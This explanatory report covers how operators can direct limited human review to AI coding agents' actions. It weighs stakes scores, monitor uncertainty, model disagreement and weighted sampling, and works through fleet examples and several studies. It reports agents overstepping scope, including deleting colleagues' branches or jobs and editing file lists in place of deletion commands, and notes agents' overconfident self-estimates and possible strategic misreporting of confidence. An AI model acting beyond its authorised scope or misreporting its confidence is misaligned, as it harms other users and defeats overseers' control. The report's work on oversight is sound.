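The table gives impact-weighted failures, averaged over 30 replays of the recorded trials. The policy found 5.0 times as many impact-weighted failures per dollar as uniform testing at 50 trials, but only 1.16 times as many at 700. These figures include the cost of simulating the customer but not of running the agent. At the smallest budget, uniform testing used 34% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 2.8% for the policy. By 700 trials, the policy had found nearly every failure in the collection, and uniform testing was catching up.

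Stakes account for less of this gain than the ratio of 3.5 might suggest. A simpler policy that ignored impact and concentrated on scenarios that had failed before reached 166 with 50 trials. Multiplying its observed failure rates by the impact score raised this to 205. About two thirds of the full policy's gain over uniform testing therefore came from learning where failures happen, and about a quarter from adding stakes. The study did not test a pure stakes rule, which would use impact alone.

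The study also chose tests, which researchers can repeat, rather than live actions. The published figures imply that more than 40% of uniformly chosen trials failed, about a hundred times the fleet's base rate. With failures that common, the policy could learn within a few trials which scenarios to repeat. Reviewers who find a handful of harmful actions a day would learn much more slowly.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong impact score could make their policy systematically neglect serious scenarios. They also warn against treating a scenario with few trials as verified safe, because it is unexamined.

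### When the score is wrong

The same warning applies even more to a cut-off. If the fleet's score wrongly rates one of the four high-stakes harmful actions as medium, the harm found falls from 400 units to 300, and the reviewers cannot notice the error because they never see the action. A uniform sample would still have a 2% chance of including it.

Scoring errors are likely because the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the project's build script makes it delete the source code and its version history. A score based only on the command's text would be the same in both cases.

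Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives a monitor a short report of the effects. If the monitor blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which the harm is hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same command. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for the other systems, and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

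This is good evidence that scoring a command by its observed effects works better than scoring it by its wording. But the method works only for effects that the system can reverse. Caper switches off outside network access during the trial run, so it can record an attempt to send data but can't show what would follow. A trial run is therefore less useful for emails and payments, which are high-stakes because nobody can take them back.

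An action's stakes can also depend on its context. Anthropic notes that pushing code to a team's private repository may be routine, but pushing the same code to a public one may be a leak, and its monitor now checks the destination. For remote systems, the default settings rely partly on names and treat any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive. A production server without "prod" in its name might not get that protection until the operator lists it.

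### A stress test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on work where mistakes about scope are easy to make. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many objects they cover and whether the system affected is low-impact or high-impact. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job that is listed next to similar jobs belonging to other people.

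The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 were unsafe because they went beyond the permitted targets. Auto mode allowed 115 of these (81%), including 51 edits to files inside the project folder, the tier that the monitor does not check. Most of these edits came from the file-removal tasks, where the agent often could not find the usual deletion command and instead edited the file that listed the stored objects. The agent used whichever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues stress that it was not trying to evade the monitor (deliberate evasion would be a harder problem).

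Checking those edits would have closed only part of the gap. Among the 160 actions the monitor did check, it blocked 27 of 91 unsafe ones (30%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32%), so on these tasks its decisions were almost useless for telling them apart.

Auto mode blocked more actions on high-impact systems than on low-impact ones, but it did not get better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. It missed 75% of unsafe actions on high-impact systems, down from 88% on low-impact ones, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request covered a wide range, although Ji and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the mix of tasks. For example, a command to delete one named branch looks minor even if the branch belongs to a colleague.

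Ji and colleagues measured the 81% miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, using the version of auto mode available in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, so it doesn't represent auto mode's ordinary miss rate. Anthropic had measured a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions, but Ji and colleagues say the two figures are not comparable. Anthropic's figure is also based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

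The problem persists in newer versions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the 128 tasks on later releases of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a similar tool from Alibaba, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Of the out-of-scope actions that reached a monitor, Claude Code approved 13 of 24 (54%), Codex 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%). The Claude Code figure is imprecise because repeated judgements of the same 24 actions gave between 10 and 16 misses. Replacing the monitors with stronger models reduced misses only for Claude Code, and only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the program treats as a block.

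The rerun also shows that the ambiguity accounts for many of the misses. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be deleted. When Yang and colleagues added these rules to the requests, the monitors' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the monitors also blocked fewer authorised actions. Agents given the rules at the start proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

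These misses still count as harmful actions, because a colleague who loses a file is harmed even if the user forgot to say whose files to spare. But the monitors lacked information that no stakes score could have supplied, and asking the user would have been a better remedy. Left to themselves, agents seem more inclined to guess than to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and a third agent vague instructions for 69 families of operations tasks. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, and signs that an action would affect many systems barely reduced the agents' readiness to act.

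Some errors remained even when the rules were complete, and Codex's errors came partly from how its monitor uses stakes. The monitor rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always on the grounds that the action was reversible or small in scope.

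## When does a model's uncertainty point reviewers to the right actions?

Reviewers who read the fleet's 200 high-stakes actions spend most of their time on the 196 that are fine. An uncertainty rule sends them the actions that a model is least certain about. This can make better use of their time, but only if the model tends to be uncertain about the actions it gets wrong.

### Whose uncertainty, and how to score it

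An operator can measure the agent's own uncertainty, a separate monitor's uncertainty, or how much several models disagree when shown the same action.

An agent's uncertainty is often about something other than harm. An agent may be correctly certain that a command will delete a branch, but not consider that a colleague still needs the branch. When Anthropic looked at why Claude Code stops work, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

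Suppose a monitor gives an action a 70% chance of being fine and a 30% chance of being harmful. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest probability, or 0.3 here. Entropy adds up −p log₂ p over the possible answers, which gives 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits. With two answers, it ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. Margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, 0.4 here, and a smaller margin means more uncertainty.

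Margin, entropy and one minus the highest probability all rank actions in the same order when there are only two possible answers. They can disagree when the monitor has three options, such as allowing an action, asking the user or blocking it. Margin ranks probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% as more uncertain than 50%, 25% and 25%, because the gap between the two highest is 0 rather than 0.25. Entropy ranks them the other way, at 1 bit and 1.5 bits. One minus the highest probability is 0.5 for both, so it ranks them equally.

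### Selective classification

In selective classification, a system decides the cases it is sure of and passes on the rest. The share it decides itself is its coverage, so a budget of 200 reviews for 10,000 actions means 98% coverage.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best cut-off for when an agent should escalate a decision to a human. If the agent is right with probability p, the expected harm from acting is (1 − p) times the harm of an error. The agent should escalate when this exceeds the burden of a review, which happens when p is below 1 − (burden of a review ÷ harm of an error). If an error is four times as bad as a review, the agent should escalate whenever p is below 75%. If a review in the fleet is as bad as half a unit of harm, the cut-off is 50% for low-stakes actions, 95% for medium-stakes ones and 99.5% for high-stakes ones, so a single cut-off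 would be wrong for at least two of the three.

An operator with a fixed budget can set the cut-off from the uncertainty scores alone. *LEASH* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, passes uncertain tasks to a stronger model. It scores a set of reference tasks and sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of them scores above it. It checks the instruction before work starts and each action afterwards. If the operator wants to pass on 20% of tasks and the instruction check passes on 10%, the action check has to pass on 11% of the rest.

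Both kinds of cut-off depend on how well the score separates the model's mistakes from its correct decisions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that is less confident in every mistake than in any correct decision. A monitor that approves all of the fleet's actions makes 42 mistakes, and an ideal ranking would put all 42 among the 200 actions that people read.

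*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a real monitor on 125 coding-agent actions. Simple rules scored the risk of the clear cases, Claude Haiku scored the ambiguous ones, and every action above a cut-off went to a person. To catch every dangerous action, the monitor had to send people nearly all the safe ones too. Replacing Haiku with the stronger Claude Sonnet helped only modestly. The monitor would probably do better on ordinary traffic, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases. Turan also labelled the cases alone. Still, the result shows that a model can score every action without identifying which ones are safe to skip.

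### Confident errors

Ranking actions by uncertainty directs reviewers to those near the decision boundary, where a little more information could change the model's classification, but not to those the model misclassifies with high confidence. If a monitor assigns a 99.9% probability to a harmful action being safe, that action ranks near the bottom of the queue, alongside routine file searches, and no one reviews it.

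*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that language models can give false answers with high certainty, that some of these errors recur across different settings, and that existing remedies do little about them. Asking the model again is therefore unlikely to expose such an error.

Coding agents are also poor at recognising their own failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, on 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%, GPT predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Across all the methods tested, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or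 higher.

An operator with a fixed budget only needs actions ranked in the right order, so overconfidence alone would not matter. If every estimate were 40 points too high, the least confident 2% would still be the same actions. But the ranking was also poor. Given one successful and one failed solution at random, the second agent rated the successful one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking it to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT, they fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, which would leave the review order mostly unchanged. For Gemini and Claude, they fell more for failures, but the samples were too small to be sure of the difference.

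Agents' confidence during a task is not much more useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

Models also differ in how unsure they must be before they ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation, and found them overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini was as likely to escalate as to act at about 53% accuracy, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Switching models could therefore sharply change the number of reviews if the agent decides when to ask. One model trained to compare the expected costs made almost perfect escalation decisions when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction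 was likely to be, but only about 84% of its decisions were correct when the prompt did not. All these results assume that the agent reports its confidence honestly, which a strategic agent might not do.

### Disagreement among models

Asking several models often fails to expose one model's confident errors because the others share them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In general, n correlated judges are equivalent to roughly n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) independent ones, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4.

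Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But in the newer comparison by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the weaker models were right only 66% of the time, so the larger panel would probably also disagree about many harmless actions.

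Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied confident errors by Jev, a model that grades work against a rubric and reports its confidence in each grade. When other language models judged the cases behind Jev's most confident errors, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's least confident grades to another model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even with ideal cut-offs. The graded work was mainly essays, exam answers and chatbot replies, and some of the shared errors may reflect human graders' unstated conventions. Shared errors may therefore be less common when models judge whether an action is harmful, but an operator could check this only by having humans review actions on which the models agree.

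### The fleet under an uncertainty rule

Suppose 12 of the fleet's 200 most uncertain actions are harmful, of which one is high-stakes, five are medium-stakes and six are low-stakes. The 12 harmful actions account for 100 + 50 + 6 = 156 units of harm.

| Rule | Harmful actions found | Share of the 42 | Units of harm found | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 0.84 | 2% | 12 | 2% |
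| Stakes cut-off | 4 | 10% | 400 | 67% |
| Uncertainty cut-off | 12 | 29% | 156 | 26% |

The uncertainty rule finds three times as many harmful actions as the stakes rule but well under half as much harm. Most of that harm comes from a single high-stakes action, without which the total would be 56 units. Even if the rule found three of the four high-stakes harmful actions, along with the same medium- and low-stakes ones, the total would be only 356 units. An operator who cares about the number of mistakes found, perhaps to collect examples for training a monitor, might still prefer the uncertainty rule.

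Like the stakes cut-off, the rule provides little information about the total, because the other 30 harmful actions have no chance of review. Using uncertainty to choose actions can make an estimate more precise, but only if every action has some chance of being selected, as in the design that Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*.

### Reviews that change a decision

A model's uncertainty about an action also does not indicate whether a person's answer would change the decision. For example, suppose a doctor treats a disease only when its probability is above 50%. If a radiologist's opinion raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the doctor has learned something but still will not treat the patient.

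*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* gives a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the model's decision after hearing the person's answer. If no possible answer would change the decision, the value is zero. The paper then tests whether this value helps allocate a limited number of reviews.

The test used 500 chest X-rays, an image-recognition model and five radiologists. Each radiologist judged five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs, and the majority view of the other four served as the truth. For each pair, a ranking rule chose 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the X-rays for review. A formula combined the radiologist's reading with the model's probability to decide the reviewed X-rays, and the model alone decided the rest.

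The study compared five ranking rules, along with random selection:

- Expected gain predicts what the radiologist might answer and how much better the resulting decision would be.
- Margin measures the distance to the point where the decision flips, taking the costs of errors into account.
- Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and ignores costs.
- Residual expertise measures how much the radiologist would improve the model's prediction, whether or not the decision changes.
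- Learned deferral uses a classifier trained to recognise cases where the radiologist's answer improves the decision.

| Costs of errors | Budget | Expected gain | Margin | Entropy | Residual expertise | Learned deferral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Equal | 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Equal | 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
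| Equal | 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 20.2 |
| Missed disease five times as costly | 5% | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Missed disease five times as costly | 10% | 10.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| Missed disease five times as costly | 20% | 19.1 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| Missed disease five times as costly | 50% | 41.1 | 41.6 | 29.6 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 26.6 |

The figures are gains in reward per 100 X-rays over using the model alone. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the model's decision changes at a probability of 50%. Entropy also peaks there, so ranking by entropy or by margin selects the same cases. Ranking by expected gain does somewhat better than both because it also uses a prediction of which of those cases the radiologist can correct.

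When missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should treat at any probability above one in six. Ranking cases by entropy still prioritises those near 50%, where the radiologist's answer is less likely to change the decision to treat. Entropy does worse than expected gain at every budget, while margin does about as well as expected gain. Most of expected gain's advantage over entropy therefore comes from accounting for how bad each error is, and predicting the radiologist's answer adds little.

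Expected gain had no useful advantage when false alarms counted five times as much. No rule gained more than about 0.3 per 100 X-rays in that case, and in 18 of the 25 pairs the estimated value of a review was zero for every X-ray. Expected gain's lead over entropy also almost disappeared in one part of a larger comparison, with six models and eight radiologists. When errors counted equally and the budget was 5%, the two rules gained 4.07 and 4.03, respectively.

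One ranking of X-rays for review treated all errors as equally harmful, when a missed disease was actually five times as harmful. At review budgets up to 20%, it selected none of the X-rays that the correct ranking selected.

The X-ray model was wrong far more often than the fleet's agents. With equal costs, reviewing a randomly chosen X-ray improved the decision nearly 40% of the time on balance. Reviewing a randomly chosen action in the fleet finds a harmful one 0.42% of the time. With so few harmful actions to learn from, an operator would find it much harder to predict which reviews would change a decision.

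### Sending people to parts of a task

The same reasoning applies when a person reviews only part of a piece of work. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and ethics. A language model scored all ten, and a selection rule decided which ones a person should also judge. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies two quantities: how much the human judgement varies in ways the model's score does not predict, and how strongly that unexplained part affects the paper's overall rating.

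If a model always scores originality two points too high, subtracting two points corrects it, so there is nothing to ask reviewers. Human review is much more useful when a model gives nearly every paper the same score, even if its average is right, because those scores barely distinguish one paper from another. The rule therefore doesn't select for the largest gap between human and model scores.

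On 3,408 conference submissions, human judgements of three aspects, combined with the model's scores, predicted the average reviewer rating about as well as human judgements of all ten. With GPT-5-mini, the average error was 0.475 points using three aspects and 0.481 using ten. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement between human and model did clearly worse, and choosing by importance alone was often worse than choosing at random. These results are probably optimistic, because a language model extracted the human judgements from the same reviews whose ratings were being predicted. Tan and colleagues found a somewhat smaller benefit when they predicted other reviewers' ratings instead.

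For every paper, the rule picked evidence, originality and significance, and it never picked ethics. Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so the human signal on ethics hardly varied and the rule gave it almost no weight. Harmful agent actions are rarer still, and a rule that learns from past reviews could neglect them for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge aspects such as ethics and safety and fully review a random share of cases.

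### Combining uncertainty with stakes

Together, these studies support the general principle that the value of a review is the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by what the change is worth. If unreviewed actions go ahead and reviewers recognise every harmful one, the chance of a change is the probability that the action is harmful. Suppose preventing harm is worth 1 unit for a low-stakes action and 100 units for a high-stakes one. Reviewing a low-stakes action that is 50% likely to be harmful is then worth 0.5 units, while reviewing a high-stakes action that is 2% likely to be harmful is worth 2 units. The high-stakes review is worth four times as much, even though the entropy for that action is only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for the low-stakes action.

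The value of the change also depends on its timing. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected outcome with and without an intervention, because a high risk of failure doesn't justify intervening when it is too late to help.

Multiplying the probability of harm by the stakes does not prevent confident errors, because the probability still comes from a model. If a monitor assigns a harmful high-stakes action a 0.01% chance of being harmful, reviewing it appears to be worth 0.01 units, a tenth of the value of reviewing an average medium-stakes action. People will see that action only if the operator spends some of the budget on actions selected by stakes alone or at random, regardless of the monitor's probability.

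## How can a targeted sample still give an unbiased estimate?

A stakes cut-off finds 400 of the fleet's 600 units of harm each day but gives no estimate of the rest. A uniform random sample gives an estimate that is right on average but finds only 12 units. An operator can get much of both benefits by giving every action some chance of review, giving riskier actions a higher chance, and correcting for these unequal chances afterwards. Suppose reviewers draw 120 of the 200 high-stakes actions at random each day, 50 of the 1,800 medium-stakes ones and 30 of the 8,000 low-stakes ones. The chances of review, called inclusion probabilities, are then 60%, 2.8% and 0.375%.

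### Why the harm rate among reviewed actions misleads

With this design, reviewers find on average 2.4 harmful high-stakes actions a day, 0.5 medium-stakes ones and 0.075 low-stakes ones. That is about 3 in 200 reviewed actions, or 1.5%, while the true base rate is 0.42%. An operator who applied the 1.5% to the whole log would report 149 harmful actions instead of 42. The same mistake overstates the amount of harm much more. Reviewers find about 245 units a day, and multiplying by 50, as for a uniform sample, gives more than 12,000, about twenty times the true total.

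The error also changes with the selection rule, so the reviewed rate is an unreliable guide to trends. If the operator moves reviews from low-stakes to high-stakes actions, or buys a monitor that ranks actions better, the rate rises even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a social media platform on which 0.482% of views went to content that broke the rules. Violations made up 0.5% of the sampled items when the sampling ignored a model's risk score, 1.9% when it used the score, and 20% when it favoured high scores very strongly.

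*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) tests ways of picking the best of several options using automated scores and a limited number of human audits. It warns that estimates can stay biased if they use selectively audited results without correction. Collecting more reviews of the same kind does not remove this bias.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Counting each reviewed action as one divided by its inclusion probability corrects for the targeting. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this method in 1952. In the fleet, a reviewed high-stakes action counts as 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 actions, because reviewers read 120 of every 200. A medium-stakes action counts as 36, and a low-stakes one as 267.

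Suppose reviewers find two harmful high-stakes actions and one harmful medium-stakes action one day. The estimated number of harmful actions is 2 × 1.67 + 36, or about 39, compared with a true number of 42. The estimated harm is 2 × 167 + 360, or about 693 units, compared with a true value of 600.

To see why this works in general, let yᵢ be the quantity of interest for action i, such as its harm in units, and let πᵢ be the action's inclusion probability. Let Rᵢ be 1 if reviewers read the action and 0 if they don't. The estimate of the total is the sum of Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over the whole log. Only Rᵢ is random, and its average over repeated samples is πᵢ, so:

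average of the estimate = Σ (average of Rᵢ) × yᵢ/πᵢ

= Σ πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ, which is the true total.

This proof holds even if the stakes score and the monitor are worthless. A worthless score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The draws also don't need to be independent of one another, so reviewers can fix the number they take from each class.

The proof requires the operator to know every action's inclusion probability, which is the chance that a reviewer actually reads it. This is easy to get wrong. A reviewer who skips a tedious database migration lowers its probability by an unknown amount. Reviewers may also run out of time before they finish the queue. If the queue is in random order, stopping early lowers every probability in the same proportion, and the operator can adjust for it. That adjustment fails if the queue is sorted by risk, because the unread actions are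 then all safe-looking ones.

People will also want to review actions that alarm them, whether or not the random draw picked them. These reviews won't bias the estimate if the operator calculates it using only the actions that the draw picked. The operator therefore needs to record the draw and its probabilities, as well as which actions people reviewed.

The other requirement is that no inclusion probability is zero. An action with no chance of review never enters the sum, so the estimate falls short by the total harm of all such actions. Under the stakes cut-off, the weighted estimate averages 400 units and misses the other 200, which no choice of weights can recover. A coverage floor prevents this by giving every action a minimum inclusion probability above zero, however safe the action looks. The floor takes some reviews away from the actions where reviewers would find the most harm.

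### Sampling in proportion to size

Financial auditors have long used a design of this kind, called monetary-unit sampling. An auditor with $1 million of invoices treats them as a line of a million dollars. To make 50 selections, the auditor picks a random dollar among the first 20,000, takes every 20,000th dollar after it, and examines the invoices those dollars belong to. A $10,000 invoice has a 50% chance of being selected, and a $200 invoice has a 1% chance. Any invoice of $20,000 or more is certain to be selected. If the $10,000 invoice is selected and overstates the true amount by $2,000, the auditor divides the $2,000 by 0.5 and counts $4,000 of error in the ledger.

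Statisticians call the general method sampling with probability proportional to size. It works best when the quantity of interest is roughly proportional to size. If it were exactly proportional, yᵢ/πᵢ would be the same for every action, and any sample of a fixed number of actions would give the true total.

For example, the graded rule described earlier includes high-, medium- and low-stakes actions with probabilities of 43%, 4.3% and 0.43%. Each harmful high-stakes action that reviewers find therefore adds 100 ÷ 0.43, or about 230 units, to the estimate. A harmful medium-stakes action adds 10 ÷ 0.043, which is also 230, and a harmful low-stakes action adds the same amount. The day's estimate is 230 units times the number of harmful actions that reviewers find, which averages 2.6. The remaining error, about 310 units, comes from day-to-day variation in that number, which a stakes score cannot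 predict.

### The best design depends on what the operator wants to estimate

If the draws are independent, the variance of the weighted estimate is the sum of yᵢ² × (1/πᵢ − 1) over all actions in the log. This is the formula used earlier for the uniform sample, except that the inclusion probability can now differ between actions. An action adds a lot of variance if it does a lot of harm and has a small chance of review.

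Under the 120, 50 and 30 design, the high-stakes class contributes 40,000 × 0.67, or about 26,700, to the variance of the estimated total harm. The medium-stakes class contributes 1,800 × 35, or 63,000, and the low-stakes class 20 × 266, or about 5,300. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 308 units, and fixing the number of reviews in each class lowers it slightly, to 307. The uniform sample's standard error was 1,431. Averaging daily estimates until the standard error is a fifth of the true value now takes about 7 days of reviews instead of 142.

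However, the estimate of the number of harmful actions gets worse. Its standard error rises from about 45 to about 77, and averaging daily estimates until the error falls to a fifth of the true value takes 84 days instead of 29. Nearly half of the harmful actions are low-stakes, and this design reviews only 30 low-stakes actions a day. On about 93% of days, reviewers find no harmful actions among those 30, so the estimate omits all 20 harmful low-stakes actions. On most of the other days they find one, which adds 267 to the estimate, though the true total is 42.

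In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best way to divide a sample between classes. Each class should get reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation, within that class, of the quantity being estimated. For harm, the standard deviations in the fleet are about 14 units in the high-stakes class, 1 in the medium and 0.05 in the low. Multiplying by the class sizes gives about 2,800, 1,800 and 400, so the 200 reviews should be split into 112, 72 and 16. For the count, the same calculation gives a split of 9, 59 and 132.

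| Reviews of high-, medium- and low-stakes actions | Standard error of the count (true value 42) | Standard error of the harm (true value 600 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample (4, 36 and 160 on average) | 45 | 1,431 |
| 120, 50 and 30 | 77 | 307 |
| 112, 72 and 16 (best for the harm) | 102 | 289 |
| 9, 59 and 132 (best for the count) | 42 | 943 |

The design that best estimates the count is barely better than a uniform sample, and the one that best estimates the harm more than doubles the error in the count. An operator therefore has to decide which estimate matters before choosing the probabilities. The exact split matters less, since 120, 50 and 30 estimates the harm almost as well as the best possible split.

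Effective sample size expresses this comparison as a number of reviews. It is the size of the uniform random sample that would give the same precision as the one drawn. The 200 reviews in the 120, 50 and 30 design estimate the total harm as precisely as about 3,080 uniform random reviews would, but they estimate the count only as precisely as 70 would.

Survey statisticians often use Leslie Kish's shortcut for effective sample size, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For this design it gives about 45, whatever the operator is estimating. The shortcut is reasonable when the weights are unrelated to the quantity of interest, but here the operator chose them based on harm, so anyone relying on it would reject a design that is excellent for measuring harm.

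A real operator also has to estimate the standard error from the sample, and with so few harmful actions that estimate can be badly wrong. On the day when reviewers found two harmful high-stakes actions and one harmful medium-stakes action, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 36 for the count, less than half the true figure. It omits the low-stakes class's contribution because the reviewers happened to find no harmful actions there. Pooling several weeks of reviews before calculating the error is much safer.

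### Adding a model's predictions

Inverse-probability weighting uses a model's scores only to choose which actions to review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use the model's predictions in the estimate itself. If fᵢ is the predicted harm of action i, their method, adapted to a total, gives:

estimate = Σ fᵢ + Σ Rᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum adds up the model's predictions for every action in the log. The second corrects that total by adding, for each reviewed action, the observed harm minus the predicted harm, divided by the action's inclusion probability. If the model predicts 30 units of harm for an action with a 60% chance of review, and the reviewer finds it harmless, the estimate falls by 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50 units. If every prediction is zero, the formula reduces to the Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

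The two-line proof still applies, with yᵢ − fᵢ in place of yᵢ, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. When the inclusion probabilities are uniform, the method is called prediction-powered inference, which became popular in machine learning from 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that, for averages, the formula is algebraically the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) agrees, but adds that most newer work goes beyond averages and totals to quantities such as regression coefficients.

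For an average over N actions, Zrnic and Candès give the variance as:

variance = (1/N) × [Var(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]

The first variance term accounts for treating the data as a sample from a wider population, so an operator who only wants the total for one day's log can drop it. The remaining variance depends on the model's errors rather than the harm itself, so an action that does a lot of harm adds little variance if the model predicted that harm.

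The formula also shows which inclusion probabilities are best. With a fixed budget, the operator wants to minimise the sum of eᵢ²/πᵢ, where eᵢ is the typical size of the model's error on action i. Raising πᵢ slightly reduces this sum at a rate of eᵢ²/πᵢ². If that rate were higher for one action than for another, moving some probability to it would lower the variance, so at the best allocation the rates are equal and πᵢ is proportional to eᵢ. If the budget is measured in hours, the same argument implies that an action that takes four times as long to review as another with the same typical error should have half the inclusion probability.

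Suppose a monitor estimates that an action has probability p of being harmful, and the harm would be s units. The best prediction of the harm is s × p, and its typical error is s × √(p(1 − p)). This error is 14 units for a high-stakes action (s = 100) with a 2% chance of being harmful, and 0.5 units for a low-stakes action (s = 1) with a 50% chance. The high-stakes action should therefore be 28 times as likely to get a review. For detection, the value of a review is s × p, so reviewing the high-stakes action was worth only four times as much.

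The difference between sampling for detection and sampling for estimation matters most for actions that look safe. Reviewing a high-stakes action with a 0.01% chance of being harmful is worth 1/200 as much for detection as reviewing one with a 2% chance, but its inclusion probability for estimation should be 1/14 as high. If a monitor correctly assigns an action a 100% chance of being harmful, reviewing it doesn't improve the estimate, though someone should still stop the action.

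Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating the share of people who approved of each candidate's political messaging. A model predicted each person's answer from background information such as age and party, and the method favoured people whose answers the model was unsure of. For Joe Biden's messaging, it needed over 85% fewer responses than an ordinary random survey to reach the same precision, and for Donald Trump's over 70% fewer. Most of this gain came from the predictions. Compared with a uniform sample that used the same predictions, choosing whom to ask reduced the number of responses needed by about 25%.

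The choice mattered more in census data on age and income, where it saved over 60%. These results are encouraging, but approval and income vary a lot from person to person, while almost all of the fleet's actions are harmless. A model that predicts "harmless" for every action is right 99.58% of the time but doesn't improve the estimate. Even a model that correctly predicts the average harm in each class only lowers the standard error from 308 units to about 306. To do better, it would have to tell harmful actions from harmless ones within a class, and the monitors in the previous sections did this poorly on difficult cases.

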